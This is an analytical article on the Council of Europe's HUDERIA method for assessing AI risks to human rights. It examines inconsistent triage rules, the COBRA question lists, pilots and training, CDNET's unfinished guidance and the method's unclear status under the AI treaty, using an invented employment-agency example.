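Some changes that can prompt a review occur in the system or its management, such as new data, a redesign, a different supplier, integration with other software, a security weakness or an incident that causes harm. Others occur outside it, including new laws, new ways of recording data, and shifts in behaviour that make the training data unrepresentative. At the agency, reasons for review would include a software update, or a new right to care leave that led more people to take career breaks.

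Reviews should reflect how the system interacts with its surroundings and the people it affects, and may need to be more frequent in fast-changing settings. The user decides the exact triggers, thresholds and intervals. In September 2024 the CAI had asked for better guidance on when a change should lead to a new review. The final text gives useful examples of such changes but does not specify how large a change must be.

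### Same ratings, different triage

The Methodology has a more serious omission at triage, where it names four variables but gives no rule for combining them. Suppose two teams at the agency rate the harm to people with gaps on a scale from 1 (lowest concern) to 4 (highest) and agree on every rating.

| Variable | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3 | People lose a fair chance of work for reasons linked to illness or care |
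| Scope | 1 | 900 of 10,000 applicants |
| Reversibility | 2 | The agency can reconsider people, but some contracts will have ended |
| Probability | 3 | The trial run showed the pattern |

Two teams can both follow the Methodology and give a harm the same ratings, yet reach different decisions about whether to assess it fully. For example, a harm might rate 3 on scale, 3 on probability, and 1 and 2 on the other two measures. One team averages the ratings and carries out a full assessment if the average is at least 2.5. The average here is 2.25, so that team stops. The other team fully assesses any harm that rates at least 3 on both scale and probability, so it continues.

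The averaging team's result also depends heavily on how it judges scope. If it based scope on the 90% exposure among people with gaps and raised the rating to 2, the average would be exactly 2.5 and the team would continue.

Under the Methodology, a rule for combining the variables "may take into account" both grave harms to few people and mild harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it may also take into account wide and long-lasting effects. This guidance counts against a simple average, in which a low scope rating can hide a grave harm, but does not rule out averaging. The Methodology also does not advise teams to choose their rule before they rate the harms, so a team that wants to avoid further work could compare several rules and keep the most lenient.

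The Council of Europe leaves the choice open because serious impacts can justify a range of responses, depending on national law, the industry, the system and its context. Authorities or, where applicable, project teams may use numbers, words or a mixture. This is reasonable for a method that has to work in many countries. A national authority could remove the inconsistency within its country by setting one rule for all its agencies. The problem is greatest where no authority has done so and each team makes its own rule.

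### The dispute over scoring rights

The same difficulty arises under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires some users of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before putting them into use. They must keep the assessment up to date and notify the market surveillance authority, a national enforcement body, of the results. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026. The draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and organisations will have to use the final version. A public employment agency in the EU would probably need a FRIA for its classifier, because the Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk. The agency could reuse material from a HUDERIA assessment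 but could not submit that assessment instead.

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has proposed a way to carry out such assessments. His article *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Turing Institute's 2021 HUDERIA proposal for summing scores and sorting the number of people affected into fixed bands, and argues that effects on democracy are hard to measure. The article appeared in August of that year, three months before the CAI adopted the Methodology, which neither sums scores nor uses fixed bands. His point about democracy still applies, because "wide and long-lasting" describes what a team should look for but not how to measure it.

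Instead of an index, Mantelero proposes a matrix that rates each right on four levels, without numbers or a combined score. He also prepared a guidance note for EU-funded researchers, which the Commission's research department published in May 2026. The note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), is meant for ethics reviews of research projects and "does not constitute official EU guidance". According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), it rates each right as low, medium, high or very high, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. Each rating reflects how likely and serious the harm is, how many people are at risk and how hard the harm is to repair. These factors closely match HUDERIA's four variables. Because Mantelero wrote both texts, the note suggests that his method is spreading but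 is not independent support for it.

A fixed matrix would solve part of the agency's problem. Two teams that agreed on the ratings would get the same result, and a low privacy risk could not offset a high risk of discrimination. HUDERIA users also consider each harm separately, but they can still average the results afterwards. The matrix would not determine whether 900 people is a small number or 90% a large share. The agency would also need a rule for combining the separate results into one decision about the system, such as requiring a full assessment if any result is "high".

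Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, are more concerned with the ratings themselves. They argue that interference with a right comes in degrees, even though courts may treat a violation as a yes-or-no matter. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with private life, filming them there interferes more, and filming them in their living room interferes more still. They think the severity of interference can and should be measured, but that words such as "gravity" and "magnitude" are mostly synonyms for severity and give assessors little help. They criticise Mantelero's earlier work, among others, for this. They list the adopted HUDERIA Methodology among the frameworks they reviewed but do not assess it. The Methodology's definition of scale as the "seriousness" of a harm is open to the same objection, although the accompanying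 questions about who would suffer most make it more concrete.

Their alternative has three groups of parameters, each rated low, medium or high. An assessor looks at the breach of law, including its duration and reversibility; how society, the affected group and individuals perceive it; and its consequences for people's money, time and well-being. This would make the agency's ratings more informative. For instance, Malgieri and Santos suggest that a discriminatory hiring decision may be irreversible as a breach of the law, whatever happens to the applicant afterwards. Under HUDERIA's definition of reversibility, which covers only the applicant's situation, offering an equivalent contract could largely repair the harm.

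Malgieri and Santos also reject "a straightforward mathematical calculation" and leave the overall result to human judgement of all the circumstances, so two careful assessors could still disagree. Malgieri and Santos's method would give an outsider more specific reasons to examine, while Mantelero's matrix would make it easier to predict the result from the ratings. An agency could use both by basing its ratings on the detailed parameters and combining them in a matrix fixed in advance.

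The Council of Europe could have included such a matrix as a default without giving up flexibility, because the Methodology is voluntary and users could have replaced the matrix. Many organisations would probably have welcomed the help. Many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to interviews with developers, users and experts described in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI*. A small employment agency may simply average the four variables, whereas an experienced human rights team can design a sound rule for combining them.

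## Question lists, trials and use, 2025 to 2026

The CAI's next text gave small organisations more help with finding harms, but none with combining the ratings. On 5 November 2025, at its last plenary meeting, the committee adopted the COBRA Resources, the first part of the HUDERIA Model. The Council of Europe published them with the Methodology in April 2026. They consist of five lists:

- List A has 10 entries on the application context, including the sector, the law, the system's reach, past discrimination and the environment.
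- List B has 16 entries on design and development. They cover alternatives to AI, technical maturity, the system being replaced, security, data and the model.
- List C has eight entries on deployment, such as operators' training, human control and misuse.
- List E describes 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, with examples of AI risks and the treaty articles that may apply.
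- List F names 35 domains, such as border control and financial services, and matches each with areas from list E.

Each entry in lists A to C contains one or more open questions and an explanation of why the answer matters. Unlike the 2021 questionnaire, the new lists have no answer options and no rules for turning answers into a report, so the team has to decide how worrying each answer is.

### From a question to an area of concern

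The invented employment agency, whose classifier gives low rankings to applicants with career gaps, could use one question from each of the first three lists as follows.

| Question, paraphrased | Agency's answer | Area in list E |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.1: Do the sector and the training data contain patterns of discrimination? | Yes, staff passed over people with gaps for six years | 5, equality and non-discrimination |
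| B.6.1: Could the model's design introduce bias, for instance through proxies? | Yes, employment dates can stand in for illness or caring | 4, privacy and data protection, as well as 5 |
| C.5.1: Does the system have a high level of automation? | Yes for the lower half of the ranking, which nobody reads | 12, labour and employment |

Area 5 then helps the agency describe the harm more exactly. It lists 17 protected characteristics, including health, disability and parental status, and notes that discrimination can result from association with someone who has one of them. That covers an applicant who has never been ill but left work to look after a disabled parent. The explanation under C.5.1 also warns of an "illusory" sense of human oversight when people nominally supervise a task that the system largely performs.

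Only list A refers readers to list E. List A's question about children, for example, refers them to area 14, and its questions about a system's reach, the number of people affected and the duration of effects refer them to democracy and the rule of law. For lists B and C, the team has to make the connection itself, as in the last two rows of the table.

To check its answers, the agency looks up public-sector employment in List F and finds six areas. Its answers did not cover three of them: physical and mental integrity, assembly and association, and health and social security. The agency might now test whether the classifier also ranks former trade union officials low.

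A private recruitment firm using the same classifier would get different advice. List F describes private-sector employment in the same words as public-sector employment, but leaves out those three areas and adds physical liberty and education. The Council of Europe does not explain the difference.

A larger gap is that none of the 16 private-sector domains in list F includes democracy or the rule of law. A social media company that looked up "communication services" would find privacy, expression and children, among others, but nothing about elections or public debate. It would find democracy under "media", which list F places among democratic processes, or through list A's question about reach, which gives a social media recommender with a global audience as one example. The lists cover democracy only for a team that uses several of them. Because HUDERIA lets users pick the parts they want,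 a company could easily miss the harms that set the method apart from an ordinary human rights assessment.

Some of the examples in list A could also mislead a beginner. To illustrate a small number of affected people, the list describes a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, but it gives the number of charity staff (60) rather than the number of survivors. Its example of a short-term effect is a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about eviction notices, but a wrong answer could cause a tenant to miss a deadline and lose their home, which would be a long-term effect.

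In September 2024 the CAI asked for rights that suited states outside Europe, and List E partly meets that request. It cites UN treaties and the American Convention on Human Rights as well as the European texts, but not the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, although Ghana and Cameroon were observers at the CAI.

### List D and the unfinished guidance

The lists are lettered A, B, C, E and F. A footnote in the 2026 edition says that the CAI considered including a list D and leaves open whether a later committee might add one, but it doesn't give the list's subject or the reason for omitting it. The CAI decided this before its final plenary, because the draft that delegations examined there already consisted of these five lists, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting.

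The published lists help with scoping, risk factors and mapping, which are three of COBRA's four steps. No list covers the other step, triage, where teams still lack a rule for combining their ratings. A triage list would have been the most useful addition, but nothing in the footnote suggests that list D was meant to be one.

The 2026 edition lacks two other parts, which it marks as "to be developed". One is guidance on roles and responsibilities over a system's life. The other is a set of resources for stakeholder engagement, meant to help teams work out who has most at stake, what engagement should achieve and which methods suit it. The employment agency can therefore use the new lists to discover that its classifier may harm carers, but it gets no detailed help deciding which carers to consult or how.

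CDNET, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, took over the unfinished engagement guidance and the work on roles. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for both. When the committee first met in April 2026, the engagement guidance was still a draft and the work on roles had reached only a discussion paper, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). David Leslie, who led the Turing Institute's 2021 proposal, advised on both. Members wanted the engagement text to deal more with what is distinctive about AI, with people whom a system affects indirectly, and with using feedback at every stage.

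CDNET decided to examine a revised engagement draft in writing and to prepare the text on roles for adoption at its next plenary. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists that plenary for 21 to 23 October 2026 but does not report whether the committee adopted either text.

Three more components are due by the end of 2027: guidelines for public procurement, a report on how HUDERIA fits with other frameworks, and templates for documenting an assessment. CDNET must analyse the needs of different user groups by the same date. If it finishes that analysis only at the deadline, the findings will come too late to shape the other three components.

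### Training and trials

Seven months after the Methodology's adoption, about 90 people attended the HUDERIA Academy, a training course in Strasbourg from 16 to 18 June 2025. They came from justice ministries, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, security services and national parliaments, among others. The Secretariat told the CAI that initial feedback was positive and that several delegations were only then discovering the method. Positive feedback at the end of a course is weak evidence that participants went on to carry out assessments.

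The HUDERIA Platform, a series of expert meetings, followed on 19 and 20 June. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), published three days before the meeting opened, announced that 20 to 25 technical experts would comment on how practical HUDERIA was for people building and deploying AI. This is a better source of criticism than a training course because engineers can identify questions they have no means of answering. Jordi Ascensi Sala and Murielle Popa-Fabre, the two experts who ran the sessions, told the CAI about the meeting, but the CAI's report does not include the engineers' criticisms.

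In September 2025 a pilot workshop in Bucharest applied the method to cybercrime. Participants worked through an invented case and looked for risk factors in data collection, the model's behaviour and dealings with stakeholders. Morgan Briggs of the Turing Institute told the CAI that practical exercises helped people become familiar with the Methodology. Because the participants shared a case, separate teams could easily have tested the problem at triage by rating the same system and comparing their decisions. The CAI's report does not mention such a comparison or give the number of participants.

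The pilot in Ukraine came closest to ordinary use. The Ministry of Digital Transformation runs a sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups, a programme in which companies develop products with advice from the authorities. Experts from other ministries, including health and education, work with the companies where needed. Olha Osinska, who heads the sandbox, presented the HUDERIA pilot to the CAI in November 2025. When Italy asked what the authorities had gained, Ukraine's delegation said the companies' difficulties gave regulators practical insights for later policy.

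That benefit is plausible, but it comes from the sandbox as a whole and might have occurred with a different assessment method. To judge HUDERIA's contribution, an outsider would need to know how many start-ups used it, which harms they found and whether they changed their products. The CAI's report mentions that Osinska explained the programme's outcomes, but it does not include them.

A second Platform met on 12 and 13 February 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026), the participants discussed the new question lists, how to fit them into existing workflows, documentation, and ways for people to complain. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and this may have made companies more candid. The summary gives the topics but not the conclusions,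 so readers cannot tell whether the experts found the question lists usable.

By April 2026 the Secretariat was also preparing a HUDERIA Health Academy with the Council's biomedicine committee and the OECD. The academy would extend the training to health care, where a wrong AI output can directly injure someone.

### Use, the online tool and the evaluation

The accounts of these events show that the Council of Europe can teach HUDERIA to officials from many institutions and that at least one government tried it with companies. They include no completed assessment and no data on whether HUDERIA changed a system or prevented a harm, or on whether its assessments are accurate, consistent or worth their cost.

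There are some signs of wider interest in HUDERIA. In April 2026 CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers, and several cited HUDERIA as a model that they "use, implement, or draw inspiration from". South Korea and Egypt, also seeking observer status, stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA. However, applicants have a reason to praise the committee's main product, and an organisation can draw inspiration from the method without carrying out an assessment.

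At a panel in May 2025, Ascensi Sala said that small companies and municipalities would need training tools and shared libraries of knowledge to use the method, according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). Sala leads technology at a research body in Andorra and headed Andorra's delegation to the CAI, so he was speaking as a supporter. Since then, Lists A to C have added 34 entries for such organisations to work through, many with several questions each, with no indication of which to answer first.

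An online tool might help by showing users only the questions that apply to them. The Turing Institute's researchers suggested a digital platform in 2021. In November 2025 Ascensi Sala and Popa-Fabre outlined possible designs, and the Secretariat proposed a feasibility study. CDNET welcomed the idea in April 2026, still describing the tool as "potential" in its report.

By 30 June 2027, CDNET also has to set up a separate website, in coordination with the OECD, for sharing experience of HUDERIA. The site could supply the completed cases that outsiders need. But CDNET's mandate gives "successful use cases" as an example of what to collect, and successes alone cannot show how often the method fails. Cases in which a team missed a harm or gave up halfway would be at least as informative.

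The Council's Directorate of Internal Oversight has begun to evaluate the organisation's work on AI. The Secretariat told the CAI in November 2025 that the evaluation would examine the relevance, effectiveness and added value of that work and help decide its future direction. CDNET's report of April 2026 does not mention any findings. The evaluation covers all the Council's activities on AI, including the treaty, so a favourable result would not necessarily mean that HUDERIA itself had worked.

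### Conflicting descriptions of HUDERIA's status

Council of Europe sources differ on whether the ministers approved the Model. According to the decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the Ministers' Deputies "took note" of the COBRA Resources on 25 February 2026. The opening pages of the published edition and the Council of Europe's web page *HUDERIA* say that the Committee of Ministers "approved" them. The decision is the better authority, and taking note of a text, which was all the CAI had requested, means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents. The publication also says that the ministers approved the Methodology in February 2025, although the CAI had also asked them only to take note of that text.

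Official descriptions also conflict on how HUDERIA relates to the treaty. The preface to the Model states that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention", but the Methodology contains no such statement. The Council's announcement of the Academy presented the Methodology as a way to "operationalise the principles" of the treaty, and CDNET's mandate describes the next piece of guidance as supporting the treaty's implementation.

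These statements are partly compatible. HUDERIA may help a state design the measures that Article 16 requires, but using it does not prove that the state has met its obligations. According to the preface, the question lists are also neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards. A government that advertises its use of HUDERIA as compliance with the treaty would therefore claim more than the text allows, and the Council's own publicity makes that mistake easier.

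Article 16 binds a state only after the state has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. Jasper Finke, who headed Germany's delegation to the CAI, named 15 signatories at the May 2025 panel, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. In April 2026 the treaty was not yet in force, and CDNET was acting as its custodian in the meantime. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău, according to a note in CDNET's report.

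The EU's ratification could not bring the treaty into force by itself. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Finke said that the EU had signed for its 27 members, which would not ratify separately. Those three must therefore come from the Council's other 19 member states, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
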